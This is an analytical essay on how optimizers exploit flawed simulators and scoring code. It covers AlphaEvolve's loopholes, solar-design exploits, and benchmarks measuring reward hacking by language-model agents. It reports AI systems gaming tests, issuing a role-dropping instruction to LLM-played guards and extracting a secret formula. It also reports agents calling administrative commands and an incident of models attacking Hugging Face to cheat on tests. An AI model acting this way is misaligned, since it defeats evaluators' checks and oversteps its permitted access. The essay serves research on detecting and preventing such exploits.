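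Soft objects remain a problem. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, trained a two-armed robot to turn a large cardboard box. The policy learned by copying successful simulated attempts rather than by maximizing a reward, so training had less opportunity to find exploits. On the fastest movement, flipping the box in under half a second, the policy succeeded in 93% of simulated trials and 82% of 40 real ones.

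Most of the real-world failures happened because the box slipped. Real cardboard gives a little under pressure and its edges round off, which reduces grip and changes the direction of the forces. The simulated box was rigid, and although the team had varied its friction between 0.8 and 1.2, this did not reproduce the way cardboard bends.

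## Do searches guided by language models exploit simulators too?

A language model can read a description of the task, unlike Sims's evolutionary search or the agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, and its training text covers facts such as why solar panels need something to stand on. A search guided by a language model might therefore recognise a cheat and propose something else. If so, Sims's twitching swimmers would be a poor guide to current systems.

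Dharna and colleagues argue the opposite, that these models' abilities can "supercharge" the old failures. Their evidence is a set of anecdotes that mostly excludes staged tests of whether a model will misbehave, so it shows that such failures occur in ordinary research, but not how often. Two projects that used Google's systems each put a language model inside a search and described the resulting exploits.

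### Where the understanding enters

One of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). It evolves computer programs, using a language model instead of random mutation to change them. The model is given some of the better programs and writes modified versions, which a program supplied by the user then runs and scores.

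The model's understanding can affect which candidates it writes, but only the score decides which of them survive.

The usual way of running AlphaEvolve further reduces the role of understanding. Each program in the population is a search with a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to find the best mathematical object it can. One call to the language model can therefore start a numerical search through millions of objects. The model may understand the problem, but the search it wrote only compares scores.

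### Solar panels that floated

Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, used a similar system to design solar collectors. A flat panel does badly when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, it catches only about a third of the light it would catch if it faced the sun. In 2012, a team led by Bernardi showed that three-dimensional shapes do better. One of these shapes, an open cube with panels on its floor and four walls, was the human design the new search had to beat.

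The search system, Empirical Research Assistance, gives a language model a program that generates a shape, along with an analysis of how well the shape performed. The model then rewrites the program to improve it. The program outputs a list of triangles, with nine numbers for the corners of each.

A simulator based on the 2012 team's code then scores the shape by the energy it collects between sunrise and sunset on 21 June. At six-minute intervals, the simulator calculates the sun's position and divides each panel into small cells. It traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun, and if the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. Otherwise, it calculates how much light enters the cell at that angle and follows the reflected light for one bounce.

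The first runs found designs that scored about four times as high as the flat panel. Some had panels floating unsupported near the top of the permitted space, so light could pass underneath. The simulator traced light but did not model gravity, so leaving panels unsupported did not lower a design's score.

Floating can't explain the whole score, though. Nothing inside a box can catch more direct sunlight than falls on the box. Compared with the light that falls on its floor alone, a cube-shaped box receives

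$$\frac{\int I\left[\cos\theta+\sin\theta\,(|\sin\phi|+|\cos\phi|)\right]dt}{\int I\cos\theta\,dt}\approx 2.2$$

times as much over that day. Here $I$ is the strength of the sunlight, $\theta$ is the sun's angle from the vertical, and $\phi$ is its compass direction measured from one side of the box. A flat panel also reflects about 15% of the light that reaches it. So even a structure that absorbed every ray would collect only about 2.6 times as much energy as the flat panel.

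If the designs scored four times as much, either the simulator counted some light more than once or some panels lay outside the box. Brenner and colleagues report exploits of both kinds. The first physics engines in this history rarely checked that energy was conserved. That check would have been useful here too, because it catches an impossible score whatever exploit produced it.

### Panels that cast no shadow

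The team's first patch tests whether a structure is connected to the ground. It starts from the triangles that touch the ground and moves to any triangle that shares a corner with one it has already reached. If it can't reach every triangle, the design loses most of its score. This rules out floating panels, but it doesn't measure strength, so a tower of panels joined only at their corners would pass. It also rules out a panel held up by a few thin poles, even though the poles would shade very little and the design might be good.

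After that patch, the search found high-scoring designs made of slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of one another. When the gap between two panels was small enough, the ray tracer didn't register that the upper one blocked light, so the lower one collected the same light again. This may have happened because ray tracers commonly ignore anything very close to the start of a ray, to prevent a surface from shading itself. A stack of ten such panels would score nearly ten times as much as one.

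The team added a penalty for overlapping panels. It also required designs to stay inside the box, because some had avoided shadows by extending beyond it. In the published prompt, the team warns the language model that any coordinate outside the box scores zero, and the scoring program enforces this rule.

After these repairs, the search produced designs that a builder could at least recognise:

| Design | Panel area allowed, relative to flat | Energy over the day (mW·h) | Relative to flat |
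|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| "High Table" (search) | 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (human) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| Cavity open to the south, with a central divider (search) | 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted Waffle" (search) | 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

(The paper describes a box 20 m wide, but these energies fit a box about 3.5 cm wide. The comparisons between designs don't depend on the scale.)

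With the same amount of panel, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than the human-designed cube. The gain is small compared with a factor of four because the cube already reached about 87% of the upper limit, and the new design reached about 90%. The High Table is arguably more useful, since it collected 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel.

A lead of 2.9% is also small enough that the simulator's remaining errors could matter. The search picked this design for its score, which comes from one ray per cell every six minutes. Brenner and colleagues report neither a physical test nor a run at finer resolution.

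The Tilted Waffle shows that the search was far from exhaustive. Its limit of 20 times the flat area also allowed the cavity design, so a perfect search would have scored at least as well under this looser limit, but this search scored slightly worse. Brenner and colleagues read the result as a sign of a physical ceiling, which is partly right, but the search also missed a better design that the limit allowed.

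### Who noticed

A second system, Google's coding agent Antigravity, found the exploits. It worked with a human expert to examine the winning designs, separate real improvements from impossible ones, and write the patches. Brenner and colleagues credit it with identifying the floating panels and proposing the connectivity test.

So an agent built on a language model could recognise a cheat that a search guided by a language model had produced. But the search was trying to find a program with a higher score, while the agent was checking whether a finished design broke the laws of physics. The agent also worked with an expert, and the paper doesn't separate what each of them noticed.

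This gives some support to a modified form of the objection. Understanding did help to remove the exploits, but at the review stage, after selection had already favoured them.

### Exploits of approximate mathematics

Similar trouble arose when Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems that involve no physics, such as packing shapes into a small space. They report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring code. Terence Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, an account of the same project, calls the system "extremely good" at finding these loopholes.

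Most of these loopholes opened where the scoring code replaced an exact condition with an approximate one. In the first problem the team attempted, the goal was a function $f$ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411, and had found a function that reaches about 0.37. The scoring code estimated the integrals numerically, by evaluating a function at a limited number of points and assuming that it doesn't vary sharply between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that made the estimate inaccurate and earned an impossibly high score.

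A modest error can greatly raise such a function's score. Suppose its tall spikes fall between the measured points, so that the code measures only half the area under $f$. The area is squared in the denominator, so the score is four times too high if the numerator is unaffected. This resembles the Euler error in Sims's swimmers, since both methods assume that nothing important happens between samples.

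As a remedy, the team proposes allowing only step functions with fixed-width steps, whose area a computer can add up directly. This restriction led to real improvements on the best known results for related problems.

Another problem is to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Nobody knows whether one exists. Tao recalls that the scoring code at first treated distances as equal if they differed by a very small amount, and that AlphaEvolve quickly exploited this by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

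Suppose a polygon one unit wide has four corners in a row, each a distance $\varepsilon$ from the next. From a point at the far end that faces the row side-on, the distances to the four corners differ by only about $\varepsilon^2$. If the corners are a millionth of a unit apart, the distances agree to about one part in a trillion, so this trick would satisfy almost any tolerance.

The version of the score that the paper describes divides the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Crowding the corners shrinks the error by about $\varepsilon^2$ at best, and the division cancels that gain. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians had already achieved. It found none with four, the unsolved case that the exploit had appeared to solve.

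### Safeguards added in advance

For other problems, the team expected exploits and blocked them beforehand. In the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A program describes the sofa's path as a list of positions, so a test that checked only those positions would let the sofa cut through the wall between them. Physics engines that test for collisions only at the end of each time step have the same weakness.

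The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

The team took a different precaution with a problem about touching cylinders. The goal was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that each touches all the others. The search could have exploited inaccuracies in the calculation by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the team required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. AlphaEvolve found a numerical solution within two hours. The solution is credible because mathematicians had already proved, after months of computing, that seven such cylinders can all touch one another.

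Precautions of this kind take work and computing time. Tao writes that designing a scoring program that can't be exploited took non-trivial human effort, for instance to replace ordinary computer arithmetic with exact arithmetic. In one problem, the team compared a fast test that was vulnerable to errors from ordinary arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the remaining eight. These results came after the team had learned to write better tests, so they don't show how often a search without those tests would have cheated.

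### When reading the task helped

Some of AlphaEvolve's results fit the objection well. One task was to stack blocks at the edge of a table so that the top one sticks out as far as possible. The team disguised the problem, giving the model little more than the scoring code. Within one or two rounds, the model had worked out the textbook answer from the code, an overhang of

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

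block widths for $n$ blocks.

The code contained a small tolerance that would have let each block lean slightly too far. The model's solution instead placed the blocks at the true limit, then moved the whole stack back slightly to pass a stricter test elsewhere in the code. Using the tolerance would have gained almost nothing, so this is weak evidence of restraint, but it shows that access to the scoring code doesn't always lead to an exploit.

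In another case, a suspicious result turned out to be right. The team thought it knew the exact range of values for which an inequality about polynomials could hold, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The search indicated that the range was slightly larger. When the team examined the polynomials, it found that it had overlooked a condition in its own analysis. Another mathematician later proved the two new inequalities that the team conjectured as a result.

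Reading the task description helped the model less when the score covered only part of the task. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one cell bare in each row and each column. The model was prompted to find a method that works for every grid size $n$, but the scoring code tested only perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square. The team plotted the results of one of these programs, and it performed unevenly at other sizes.

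This was not a cheat, and it gave the right arrangement for the Olympiad's own grid, because 2025 is a perfect square (45 squared). Thompson's evolved circuit had a similar limitation, since it worked best at the temperatures used to test it during evolution. Unlike Thompson's search, the language model had received the full request in plain English, but that did not make up for what the score left out.

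### Guards who could be talked out of their roles

A logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues invented gives the clearest evidence about what a model recognises. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and each door has a guard. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door.

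AlphaEvolve had to write a program to question the guards. Cheap language models played the guards, in effect simulating the puzzle. The score was the program's average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

Within minutes, the search found a perfect strategy based on asking a guard what it would say if asked where the $110 is. A liar has to lie about its own lie, so the two lies cancel and the answer is true. The strategy should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the question confused the cheap models. Simpler wording raised the average to $94.

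Alongside its code, AlphaEvolve's language model generated text that described the guards as the problem and then proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing within the rules of the puzzle. Later programs used questions meant to make the guards abandon their roles, and the average rose in steps to $103 and finally $110. The winning question began by instructing the guard to stop playing its role and tell the truth.

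Guards who followed the rules would have ignored that instruction. Suppose the final program opens Door B if the guard says the $110 is there, and otherwise asks the same guard about Door A. It wins $110 if it happens to ask the truthful guard. If it asks either of the other two, it always misses the $110 and wins $50 on average.

| Strategy | Average with simulated guards | Average with guards who keep to the rules |
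|---|---|---|
| Question that makes lies cancel | $83 to $94 | $110 |
| Instruction to drop the role | $110 | $70 |
| Opening a door at random | $70 | $70 |

The simulator ranked a strategy that did no better than chance above a perfect one. This flaw also pushed the search towards the exploit, because the correct answer couldn't reach the top score.

Something similar happened in a guessing game from the same project, in which AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to ask a cheap language model simple questions about the function. The model had instructions never to reveal it, but certain questions made the model quote the formula. Soon the best programs were the ones that got the formula this way fastest. The team stopped this by limiting the model's replies to "yes" and "no".

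### Three explanations

The language model in a search may produce an exploit without recognising it. It may recognise some exploits and rarely propose them, but selection keeps the few that appear. Or it may have learned in training to pursue a high score by any means that works.

The solar panels and the irregular functions are compatible with all three. A language model can write a program that adjusts a few hundred coordinates without foreseeing that two panels will end up a fraction of a millimetre apart. The solar paper includes the designs and their scores but not the model's reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether the model recognised anything.

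Ignorance can't explain at least one exploit, the one in the puzzle, because the generated text described the plan as going outside the rules before the programs carried it out. Such text isn't always a reliable account of what caused a model's output, but the model could hardly have written that proposal without representing the difference between solving the puzzle and attacking it.

Selection can lead a search to an exploit even if the model rarely proposes one. A typical solar search tries 200 candidates. If 1 proposal in 100 contained an exploit, the chance of at least one among them would be about 87%, and an exploit that scored several times higher than designs without one would almost certainly win. The system then shows high-scoring designs to the model as the starting point for more designs. If the model removed the exploit from one of these, the new candidate would score much lower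 and selection would discard it.

Training could raise the share of exploits well above 1 in 100. Dharna and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models skills such as mathematics and coding. If the automatic tests in that training have loopholes, outputs that exploit them also earn reward, and the model may become more likely to look for loopholes elsewhere.

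Neither project's results distinguish that effect from selection, or from the model following instructions, since the prompts asked for a higher score. Researchers would need to count exploits among all the proposals a model makes before selection, not just among the winners. If exploits were rare among all proposals but common among the winners, selection would be responsible. If they were common from the start, researchers could compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and with and without an instruction to avoid loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap language model with an expensive one inside AlphaEvolve, but measured how quickly each reached a good score, not how often it produced exploits.

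## How common are simulator exploits?

Nobody has measured how often a search in a physics simulator ends in an exploit. The well-known collections can't be used to calculate a rate, because their editors gathered surprising cases and had no count of the runs in which nothing odd happened. Several recent studies count every run, but most test language-model agents on office, coding and engineering tasks, which is a different kind of search.

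### How the collections were made

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors of the chosen stories became co-authors, which gave people with a good story a reason to reply. Researchers who had never seen a simulator exploit had none to report. They asked for surprises of any kind, so the 32 include valid solutions and parallels with biology as well as exploits.

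Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from public sources such as papers and interviews.

Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples began in April 2018 with about 30 entries, and readers later added about 20 more through a form. It includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely poor. That rule is sensible for a list of illustrations, but anyone estimating how often exploits occur would also have to classify the doubtful cases.

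The three sources also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some cases twice. Krakovna's list drew on the stories that Lehman and colleagues had gathered, and Krakovna also worked on the 2026 collection.

Ninety submissions are compatible with almost any rate. If they came from 1,000 experiments, 9% of experiments produced a surprise worth reporting, but if they came from 100,000, only 0.09% did.

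Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace" in modern AI. Both could be right about researchers' experience even if exploits are rare in individual runs. Suppose 1 run in 100 ends in an exploit and a typical project takes 50 runs. If the runs are independent, about 39% of projects will meet at least one exploit, and a researcher who has finished five projects has a 92% chance of having a story to tell. (Runs in one project usually share a simulator, so real exploits probably cluster more than this.)

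### What goes unreported

Other biases make exploits look rarer than they are. Researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the simulator and rerun the experiment. Lehman and colleagues explain that papers then describe the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and that reviewers often punish authors who break this convention. They also say that even experienced researchers sometimes get comical results when they first explore a new simulation. A rate based on published runs would miss most of those early runs.

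Even a paper that mentions an exploit may cover it in only a few lines. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot that learns directly on hardware. The paper says that policies exploited the simulator in the team's early attempts to transfer them to the robot, but it mentions this only to explain why learning on hardware avoids the problem.

Some exploits probably go unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly, which would catch a creature that flies into the air. Looking wouldn't catch most of the faults listed in the 2026 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gives examples from simulated communication networks and drones. A simulator might calculate throughput from the data that users try to send instead of the data that arrives, or it might fail to empty its queues between episodes, and a policy that gained from either fault would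 look like a good one.

The survey recommends running simple scripted policies before any training, including one that does nothing and one known to be bad. If these produce impossible results, the simulator is wrong. But this check would miss faults that only a trained policy can reach.

At least one count exists for learned simulators. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports 80 falls in 80 episodes, but the networks involved had all learned from one recording, so this is closer to one observation than to 80.

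### A large count in reinforcement learning

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) come closest to a survey of simulated control in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They used six automatic detectors to look for different kinds of reward hacking in 15,247 episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including four walking and running tasks in MuJoCo.

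The study's design makes it a poor guide to how common simulator exploits are. Shihab and colleagues built three of the environments to elicit hacking. Experts labelled only 2,156 episodes. Each of the other 13,091 counted as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it, a method Shihab and colleagues acknowledge is circular.

The detector for exploited bugs flags unusually extreme scores, so it could flag an excellent policy that exploits no bug. It could also miss a bug that nearly every policy exploits, because the inflated scores would be normal. In the MuJoCo tasks, the "true objective" was energy efficiency, so a simulated cheetah that runs fast but wastes energy could count as reward hacking without breaking any physical law.

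### Counts from language-model agents

Three of the following studies give usable rates, all for tool-using language models that read instructions, write code and inspect files. None of the studies measures how often evolution or reinforcement learning finds an error in a physics engine.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Each model tried each task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. Language models read every trial for signs of cheating, and people checked each reported case.

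The audit found exploit attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. In ten of these, the program returned stored copies of example parts instead of reconstructing new ones from drawings. The paper calls this the least clear-cut kind of exploit attempt. Without those ten trials, the rate is 1.0%. Adding 11 borderline cases that the audit left out to the original 38 would raise it to 1.7%.

Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any reward before the team set their scores to zero. Six of the eight had copied example parts, and three of those scored no better than the task's baseline. In the other two, the agent stored working memory outside the permitted area, and the team couldn't determine how much that helped.

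The team had worked hard to keep this number low. While building the benchmark, it told agents to get high scores without doing the engineering, sometimes gave them the grader's source code, and used the results to screen tasks. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 made it into the benchmark. The final grader ran separately on hidden cases with its own clean copy of the checking code, so agents couldn't raise their scores by editing the checks in their workspace.

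*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents more opportunities to exploit the tasks. Each task involves several steps of work with data or code and has an honest solution, but the agent's workspace may also contain a file with the answers or a checking script that tests only the format of a report. Thaman argues that this setup matches common practice in published benchmarks. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. These rates are lower bounds because the automatic rules used to detect exploits can miss new kinds.

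The paper also breaks the rates down by type of task, but some of those figures can't be right. One is 0.4%, but each model had only about 60 scored steps per type, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.7%. The overall rates are more reliable, and the gap between 0% and 13.9% is too large for small samples to explain.

In a third study, agents exploited a simulator directly, but through its software interface rather than its physics. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work out the hidden causes of drone losses by experiment. Each agent had to design a drone that would survive simulated missions. It could test up to 200 drones in up to ten batches, and its final design then flew with a fleet of 1,000.

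The interface accidentally revealed each scenario's internal name, and some names revealed the trick. One agent saw "env_shift" in a name and correctly inferred that conditions would change between the practice and the final test. A DeepSeek coding agent listed all of the interface's commands and called administrative ones that returned the simulator's true settings.

Among the 13 models affected by the leak, between 20% and 62% of trials ended with a report that repeated the hidden name. In those trials the name raised survival by 18.5 percentage points on average. The largest reported rise was from 66% to 94%, which is strange because, by the paper's calculation, the best possible designs survive 78% to 85% of the time. Either those agents gained from something besides the name, or the figures aren't directly comparable.

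Repeating a leaked name is an imperfect measure of exploitation, because an agent might repeat the name without having used it, or use it and leave it out of the report. The team discovered the leak only because the agents seemed suspiciously well informed in some reports. It then hid the names and blocked the administrative commands.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What the agents could exploit | What counted | Rate |
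|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | Little, after screening and with a separate grader | Commands that show an attempt to score without doing the work | 1.3% of trials |
| Thaman, ordinary version | Answer files and weak checks in the workspace | Any of six kinds of logged event | 6.5% on average |
| Thaman, hardened version | Much less | The same | 0.8% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | A leaked scenario name | A final report that repeats the name | 20% to 62%, depending on the model |

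Much of this depends on whether easy shortcuts are available. Thaman's two versions used the same models and tasks, and removing easy shortcuts cut the exploit rate by a factor of eight while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same. An exploit rate therefore applies to a particular optimizer in a particular environment, and there's no reason to expect a single rate for search in general.

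Exploit rates also rose for all 13 models when Thaman made the tasks harder to solve legitimately but left the shortcuts unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, which could be chance on its own, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%. Greater difficulty may also have led to box surfing in hide-and-seek, which appeared only after the hiders had blocked the easier ways into their forts.

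Training also affects how common exploits are. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings that each contain a way to cheat. In one, an agent has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The checking program tests only whether every answer has the right format, so the agent can score well by inventing a summary.

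Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after it. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase could mean a rise from 2% to 5.4% or from 20% to 54%, so these percentages can't be compared with the rates in the table. The researchers note that some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated tasks and so couldn't have cheated on them. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

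These studies differ most from physics search in their counting rule. Cole and colleagues count an attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose. Sims's swimmers would score zero on that measure because random mutations have no purpose.

The aircraft task includes a flight simulator, but the agents couldn't run the one that graded them, so they couldn't search for its flaws by trial and error. Sims's creatures, by contrast, were scored in the faulty physics simulation in every generation.

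Another result from the benchmark is closer to the optimizer's curse. On a 100-point scale, the finished work scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases the agents could see than on the hidden ones. This was partly because the hidden cases were deliberately different, but the gap was still about 11 points where both sets were drawn in the same way. Visible scores can therefore be substantially inflated even when deliberate cheating is rare.

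### The missing study

A proper estimate would need many independent searches in several physics engines. Researchers would plant known errors in each engine, including some that raise the score gradually, like the Euler error, and some that take a precise sequence of moves to exploit. They would run both evolution and reinforcement learning with different numbers of candidates, for example 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

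The researchers would then rerun every winner, including the ones that look fine, in a copy of the engine without the planted error. A large drop in score would suggest that the winner had depended on the error. A policy can also lose points just because the physics has changed slightly, so the study would need to compare this drop with the drop caused by harmless changes of a similar size.

Measuring how often searches find exploits would take many more runs than the three behind OpenAI's main hide-and-seek result. For each combination of engine, method and search effort, it would take about 250 runs to measure a rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points, and about 1,500 to measure a rate near 1% to within half a point.

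A brief search of the preprint literature found no study like this, though some work covers parts of it. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents in small game levels, including one designed for finding exploits, and mapped where the agents went as training progressed. Early on they spread across the whole level, and by the end they followed a nearly optimal path to the goal.

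In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) planted 15 faults in simulators. Their method checks relations that should always hold, such as the conservation of energy, and it identified the broken relation for all 15 faults when the measurements contained no noise. They did not test whether a search would exploit the faults.

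Planted errors would show how often a search exploits an error when one exists. Estimating the rate of exploits in ordinary research would also require knowing how many exploitable errors ordinary simulators contain. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael made a small start on this by comparing 350 pairs of releases across 11 common training environments. They found no sign that the physics had changed between versions, but they did find that Reacher, a simulated arm, gives the agent an out-of-date reading of its own position.

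## What do simulator exploits show about the risk from powerful AI?

The argument from simulator exploits to the risk from powerful AI doesn't depend on how often today's searches find them, because it concerns how the odds change as search gets stronger. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. The models and objectives that people give to AI systems contain errors.
2. A strong search tends to find behaviour that scores highly because of those errors.
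3. More capable AI searches harder and can take more kinds of action.
4. So failures that people can only imagine today become failures they should expect.
5. Some of those failures would be catastrophic.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They argue that such cases are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. By this they mean that the designers assumed something false about the world in which the robot would act. People can make the same mistake about reality. For example, the designers of a traffic system might assume, without thinking about it, that the software running the roads has no security holes, and a clever enough agent could find one.

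The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that if an objective depends on only some of the things people care about, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* makes a similar point about reward functions, which give zero weight to anything the designer leaves out.

Suppose a delivery company's system divides a fixed budget between speed and safety, and its score counts only speed. If it tries $n$ random divisions and keeps the fastest, the share left for safety averages $1/(n+1)$, which is 10% for 9 tries and 1% for 99. Safety shrinks because it competes with speed for the same money. If safety cost nothing, selecting for speed would not tend to raise or lower it.

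Dharna and colleagues accept the third step and come close to accepting the fourth. They write that a system will go outside its intended limits if it can reach its goal that way. They also warn that the worst fears about misaligned AI could come true, but they cite other researchers' work for this, and their own 26 cases don't establish it.

### How far the cases support the steps

The documented exploits show that what the first two steps describe does happen, but they can't show how often a given error leads to an exploit.

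A case from NetHack, a dungeon game, supports the third step. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and gave them extra reward for whatever a language model judged to be progress. The agents succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but they never left the first level. They killed and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate, so that every monster keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better.

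An experiment in Minecraft suggests the opposite. A glitch let OpenAI's agents get an item in their inventory without crafting it. They were rewarded for the item but couldn't use it to make anything else. Agents that started from a broad model of human play exploited the glitch, while those that started from a model trained on the opening minutes of human games did not, probably because they already knew how to craft. Exploiting the glitch would have kept them from earning the larger rewards that come later.

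A more capable system can score higher by doing the task as intended as well as by cheating, so it doesn't always gain more from cheating. Results for language models are also mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that one study found more cheating in more capable models, except for GPT models, that a second found the same pattern, except for Claude models, and that a third found the opposite. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI and so had no obvious motive to play down a clear trend.

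The fourth step therefore needs conditions. People should expect a failure if the search can reach the flaw, exploiting it scores higher than the best available behaviour that doesn't, and nobody repairs it first. Simulators give almost no direct support for the fifth step, because an exploit in a simulator usually does no more harm than wasting an experiment.

### Errors that reality corrects and errors that persist

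A sceptic can say that simulator exploits are a reason to worry less. Sims's twitching creatures would get nowhere in real water. Likewise, an AI that plans with a false model of the world will mostly fail, which makes it incompetent and far from dangerously powerful.

This is right about one kind of error. Write $W_{\text{sim}}(a)$ for what happens in the simulator when an agent behaves in way $a$, and $W_{\text{real}}(a)$ for what happens in reality. Let $M$ be the score that an outcome earns and $V$ what the outcome is worth to the people who set the task, in the same units. The simulated score then overrates the behaviour by

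$$\big[M(W_{\text{sim}}(a))-M(W_{\text{real}}(a))\big]+\big[M(W_{\text{real}}(a))-V(W_{\text{real}}(a))\big]$$

The first bracket is the error in the simulated physics, and the second is the error in what the score measures.

A cleaning robot might score 100 in simulation, with 40 points from dust that falls through a badly modelled floor, 30 from dust it pushes under a rug where its sensor can't detect it, and 30 from dust it really removes. In a real house the score drops to 60, which shows the engineers that something is wrong with the simulator. They can't tell from the score that half of the remaining points come from hidden dust. If they abandon the simulator and train the robot in the house, it can no longer exploit the floor error, but it gets better at hiding dust under the rug.

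Dharna and colleagues describe a real case of the second kind. A team used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, at a laboratory in Switzerland. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the laboratory's physicists. It did this by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The strategy worked on the real machine, so there was no failure to correct. The physicists asked the team never to use it again because they feared something would break. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

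Measurement errors also occur when a person does the measuring. In another experiment, people watched a claw on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to grasp it. The claw was simulated, but a real claw in front of a real camera would have fooled the same people. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

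The sceptic's point also has limits for errors of the first kind, which are false beliefs about physics. When a plan based on such a belief fails in the real world, the failure corrects the belief but can also do harm. A pilot who trusted the brake that scored perfectly in Feldt's simulation would have died.

*Setting ourselves up for exploitation* says that the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the worst exploits in robotics, but that an agent working on email or bank accounts trains and acts in the same digital world. Bugs it finds in training can therefore be exploited in real use too. Rogero describes how OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. The attacks succeeded because the security holes they used were in working systems. The case closely resembles the hypothetical traffic system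 that Krakovna and colleagues described six years earlier.

### Strong optimizers that succeeded

Programs that play board games use strong search and have not failed badly, so strong search alone is not enough to cause failures. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself for 40 days. David Silver, one of its developers, recalls that it rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study.

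Go has no simulator error to exploit, because a program that applies the rules of Go is the real game. The objective has no error either, since a win is exactly what the developers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues likewise attribute AlphaGo's famous unconventional move to search on a correct specification. Strong search does no harm without an error to exploit, so anyone who argues that powerful AI is dangerous because its search is strong first needs to show that such an error exists.

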